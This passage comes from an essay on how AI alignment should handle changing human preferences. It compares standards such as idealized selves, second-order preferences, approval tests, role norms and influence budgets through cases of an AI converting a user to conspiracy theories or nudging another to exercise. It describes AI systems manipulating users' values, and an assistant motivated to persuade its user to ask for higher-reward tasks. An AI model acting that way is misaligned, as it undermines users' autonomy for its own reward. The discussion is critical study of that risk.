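One older standard is what a person would want under ideal conditions. In 1952, Firth described an ideal observer who knows every fact and can picture each one vividly. Carroll and colleagues also quote the philosopher Richard Brandt's more modest description of an observer who is well informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, but otherwise normal. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed that an AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same reasoning can apply to one person. They class it as a privileged reward, with an idealized self as the judge.

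This standard works well in Bob's case. If the conspiracy theories are false, a Bob who knew all the facts wouldn't believe them and would presumably agree with his natural self. The best defence of the approach is that people already reason this way about each other. If someone picks up a glass of bleach thinking it is water, we stop them and don't feel that we have overridden their wishes.

Diana's case is harder because both of her selves may know that exercise is good for her and that the couch is comfortable, so more facts might not end their disagreement. The argument for nudging her is that her energized self is her "higher self", which Carroll and colleagues compare to the reasoning of Firth and Yudkowsky. But who Diana says she wishes she were may depend on whether we ask her before or after the workout.

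*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why this difficulty is general. If someone's preferences change because they learn something, an AI can aim for what they would want if better informed. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or a transformative experience, and the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. For example, someone who used to love opera and now loves football hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake.

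There is also a practical problem, because the AI's prediction of what an ideal Bob would want may depend on how it assumes he becomes ideal. If it assumes he reads for ten years, it has to choose the books and their order, and a different order might lead him to different conclusions.

### Preferences about preferences

A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away. The wish is a *second-order preference*, a preference about what to prefer. In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George argued that markets can leave people with desires they would rather not have, even while supplying what they desire.

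Suppose that before the AI acts, we ask Bob and Diana how they would feel about coming to want what it offers. The second row of numbers below is invented.

| | Natural Bob | Tired Diana |
|---|---|---|
| rating of the AI's action | −100 | −100 |
| rating of coming to want that action | −50 | 50 |

Diana doesn't want a nudge tonight, but she wishes she did. If the AI may change people only in ways they wish to change, it may nudge Diana but must leave Bob alone. The rule treats them differently because they gave different answers when asked whether they wished to change, and those answers aren't in the original model. Whoever wrote the rule also decided that Diana's wish to change outweighs her dislike of the nudge.

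One argument for this standard is that it lets people set the direction of their own development, without an outsider having to decide that exercise is better than rest. The standard also fits Alice's first request, in which she told her assistant how to treat her if she later wanted something else.

But natural Bob and influenced Bob may disagree about whether the change was welcome. We could ask each Bob which second-order preferences he wants to have, but their answers might conflict too, and this could go on forever. We could stop the regress by always following the second-order preferences that the person had first, which would be applying initial reward again, this time to second-order preferences.

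The AI may also have influenced the wish. Suppose Diana's trainer has spent a month telling her that fit people are more disciplined, and she now wishes she were one of them. The nudge passes the test only because of the trainer's earlier influence. If we count only wishes formed without undue influence, we need a way to identify undue influence, which the standard was supposed to provide. A designer could record Diana's wishes before she first uses the trainer. This would exclude the trainer's influence but not that of advertisers or her family, and the record would become less accurate as she changed.

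### Approval before and after a nudge

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use *nudge* to mean a way of presenting options that steers people towards one without removing the others. They proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's 2019 objection that some nudges lead people into experiences that change their values, and that those people may then approve of the nudge only because their values have changed.

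The test is sensible when a person's values stay the same. If an employer enrols its staff in a pension by default and they are later glad of the money, their approval is good evidence that the nudge helped them. But if we ask people only after the nudge, both cases pass, because influenced Bob approves of the conspiracy theories and energized Diana approves of the nudges. If we had left them alone, they would have approved of that too, so we can't use the test to choose between the options. Bykvist gives a similar example of a person who will be glad of whichever choice they make.

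We could require approval before and after the change. This blocks the influence in both cases, because natural Bob and tired Diana object to it beforehand. The rule resembles ParetoUD, though ParetoUD also consults possible selves the person never becomes. It protects people from changes they would have refused, which is a strong point in its favour, but it would also forbid a parent from insisting on swimming lessons that a child hates at first and is later grateful for.

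Pettigrew's own answer builds on the weighted average of selves in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Let the earlier self have weight w and the later self 1 − w. Over three steps, Bob's two options score

- doing nothing: 30w − 300(1 − w)
- always influencing him: −300w + 300(1 − w)

Influence scores higher if w is below about 0.65. Diana's numbers are the same, so any weight that protects Bob also leaves Diana on the couch. To treat them differently, we would have to weight natural Bob above 0.65 and tired Diana below it. There may be good reasons to do so, but they would have to come from outside the calculation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that dividing someone into selves at different times ignores the practical unity that makes them one person.

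### How the change came about

In 2023, Nora Ammann argued in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A rule that only limits influence can fail to protect legitimate changes. For example, if Alice's assistant kept refusing her burgers for twenty years, it might be blocking a legitimate change in her values.

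Ammann judges whether a change is legitimate by how it happened, not by whether the new values are better. In one example, two people come to love jazz. One suspects it has something valuable to offer and spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same new preference, but most people would object only to what the cult did. Ammann tentatively suggests that the difference lies in how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

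This approach has an advantage over asking for approval, because we don't have to decide whether the old or the new values should judge the change. But the answer depends on details that the dynamic-reward model leaves out. If Diana hired her trainer and can mute it, the nudges look legitimate, whereas Bob's conversion doesn't seem legitimate if his feed began to show him conspiracy theories without his asking. If instead Bob went looking for the videos himself and Diana's employer installed the trainer without asking her, the test would favour Bob's conversion over Diana's workouts. Some people would take that result as a reason to doubt the test. Others would accept it because they think adults are free to make themselves into conspiracy theorists.

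The requirement that people can stop the change is also ambiguous. In the model, Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the AI does nothing, so a button that stops the conspiracy theories would let him undo his conversion in a single step. Once influenced, however, he will never want to press it. The process meets the requirement if having the button is enough, but if Bob must also be able to want to press it, we need to know which of his wants are his own.

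Children are another difficulty for the self-direction standard. Parents and teachers deliberately change what children value, and a six-year-old has little power to stop them. Unless most education is illegitimate, a change in values can be acceptable even when the person did not direct it.

### The standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should not aim at preferences at all. They argue that people's preferences come from their values and reasons, and so are only evidence of them. They also argue that people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they want for their own lives. On this view, developers already train models to meet standards for a particular kind of work, and should choose those standards openly.

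Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant as the standard for a general assistant. A good assistant recognizes that it may not know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It understands that a person's values can sometimes take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also considers other people and might refuse to help someone harm them.

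This proposal easily separates Bob and Diana. Most of us expect a personal trainer to encourage a tired client, but we don't expect a news service to convert its readers. The best argument for the proposal is probably that we already use such expectations to judge human professionals, often without knowing much about a client's deepest preferences.

Roles are less helpful when people disagree about what the role requires. A good trainer encourages clients but also accepts a refusal, and it isn't obvious which of these Diana needs when she is tired. In Alice's case, respect for her autonomy and respect for her values can conflict, as they do under Anthropic's guidance for Claude. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society should settle these standards by agreement among everyone they affect. Such an agreement would have some authority, though people's idea of a good assistant may itself change after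 years of living with AI assistants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a technical way to remove an assistant's motive to influence what its user asks for. Suppose an assistant earns 5 points for planning a holiday well and 2 for completing a tax return well. If it adds up its points over many requests, it has a reason to persuade its user to ask for more holidays. They propose an assistant that compares two possible futures only if the user gives the same instructions at the same times in both. It would do each job as well as it could, but would not rank a future with more holidays against one with more tax returns.

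We could do the same with preferences by letting an AI compare two futures only if the person goes through the same cognitive states in both. This would leave nothing to compare for Bob and Diana, because in their model each sequence of cognitive states results from exactly one sequence of AI actions. The AI would have no motive to change either of them, but also no reason to leave Bob alone or to help Diana.

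Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, consider people's well-being as they form lasting relationships with AI systems that shape their preferences. They describe conflicts within one person, such as between immediate and long-term well-being, and also want to protect the person's autonomy. This helps explain why Bob's case seems easier than Diana's. Leaving Bob alone probably serves both his autonomy and his long-term well-being, whereas for Diana the nudge may serve her long-term well-being while the couch serves her comfort and autonomy.

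A well-being standard lets us consider how a person's life is going as well as what they approve of. But someone still has to define well-being and decide how much comfort or autonomy Diana should give up for her health.

### Layered preferences and a budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* divides a person's preferences at any one time into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Diana might want to rest, aim to run ten kilometres, think of herself as active and value her health. The AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints. The paper calls these constraints *meta-preferences*, but they limit what the AI may do whether or not the person holds any such preference. If we fill in some plausible details, Bob and Diana fare as follows.

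| Constraint | What it requires | Converting Bob | Nudging Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| inner coherence | little conflict between layers of preference | passes if he becomes a wholehearted believer | passes if her wants come to match her goals |
| reflective endorsement | approval by the person's final self | passes | passes |
| bounded influence | preferences close to those under a baseline policy | depends on the limits | same result as for Bob |
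| epistemic integrity | no increase in factual errors that shape preferences | fails if the theories are false | passes if the trainer is truthful |
| empowerment | more care to keep the person's options open when their preferences are uncertain | fails if he becomes closed to other views | passes if she can still choose to rest |

The requirement about factual errors gives the clearest reason to treat Bob and Diana differently, and we can apply it without deciding which Bob is the real one. The paper limits this requirement to facts and excludes moral disagreement. The requirement can't settle Alice's case, because Alice may know exactly what is in a burger and still want one.

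Coherence and endorsement are weaker protections. A fanatic may have fewer inner conflicts than anyone else, and the assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health also made her wants and goals more consistent. Reflective endorsement depends on what the person thinks at the end of the period, so it has the same weakness as approval after a nudge.

The limit on influence compares the person's preferences with those they would have under a baseline policy:

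Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under the AI's policy, average θₜ under the baseline)

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

Here d measures the distance between two preference states, B is the total budget for influence, and δ is the largest distance allowed at any step. Let natural Bob and tired Diana be 0, influenced Bob and energized Diana be 1, and inaction be the baseline. If the AI influences either person at all three steps, d is 1 after each step, for a total of 3. Because the distances are the same in both cases, no choice of B and δ can permit one and forbid the other. With B = 3 and δ = 1, the AI may convert Bob and may nudge Diana every time. With B = 2, it may not influence either of them at all three steps.

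Such a limit can still be useful when nobody can tell good influence from bad, as a speed limit prevents accidents without identifying bad drivers. But this formula doesn't quite measure what the limit is meant to restrict.

The budget covers the total distance from the baseline, added up over every step, so a small lasting change eventually uses more of it than a large brief one. If a tutor makes a pupil 0.1 units keener on reading and the effect lasts, that change uses 10 units of the budget over 100 days, even if the pupil never changes again. δ limits how far the person can be from the baseline, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. With δ = 0.1, the pupil can never be more than 0.1 units from the baseline, however slowly they change.

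The averages can also hide influence. If an AI tosses a coin to decide whether to turn a moderate, at 0, into an extremist at −1 or at 1, the average is still 0, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this.

As with the inaction policy, the choice of baseline can reverse the result. The paper suggests that in education, a human tutor may be a better comparison than minimal intervention. If we compare Diana's AI with a human trainer who always nudges her, the nudges count as no influence, and leaving her alone for three steps counts as 3 units of influence. If Bob's baseline is inaction, the formula can treat the two cases differently, but only because we assumed that a trainer's nudges are normal and conspiracy theories are not.

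*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that such choices are normative and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. The strongest argument for the framework is that designers have to write these choices down, so others can see and dispute them.

### The cost of holding people to their past

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from July 2026, models an assistant that keeps people too close to their old values. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that work best in the user's surroundings. Leaving out the influence of other people and random exploration, the model is

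change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M).

The anchoring parameter α measures how strongly the assistant pulls users towards its record of their past values. The paper calls it "alignment strength", although it works as a measure of influence. λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its record, and w is the speed at which users adapt to their surroundings. If E moves at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind it by a distance of

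(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, the distances are:

| Anchoring (α) | Updating speed (λ) | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Stronger anchoring leaves users further behind, and faster updating offsets much of this lag. The paper proves that, under steady change, the combined error of the user and the assistant always grows with α.

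The paper also includes simulations of populations of 1,000 users, each with an assistant. After a sudden change in their surroundings, users took longest to regain 90% of their previous utility when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. Faster updating shortened recovery considerably. In a separate test with a very large change, users with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted but kept relying on their assistants, because the assistants' records still matched the users' outdated values and gave them no reason to lose trust. According to the paper, very fast updating could make a real system swing back and forth.

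It interprets these losses as the result of giving all the weight to a person's past selves and none to their future selves. That is a fair warning about assistants that never update. But the model defines utility to be highest when a person's values match E, so failing to keep up with one's surroundings is bad by assumption. If everyone around Diana takes up running, an assistant that anchors her to the couch lowers her utility. An assistant that anchors Bob to his old views lowers his utility in the same way if everyone around him comes to believe conspiracy theories and E moves with them.

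The paper acknowledges that its model doesn't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, and that anchoring could protect people if, for example, respect for human rights began to erode. It also proposes an assistant that reduces its pull whenever a user's values are far from E. That assistant would reduce its pull on Bob while his friends were converting him.
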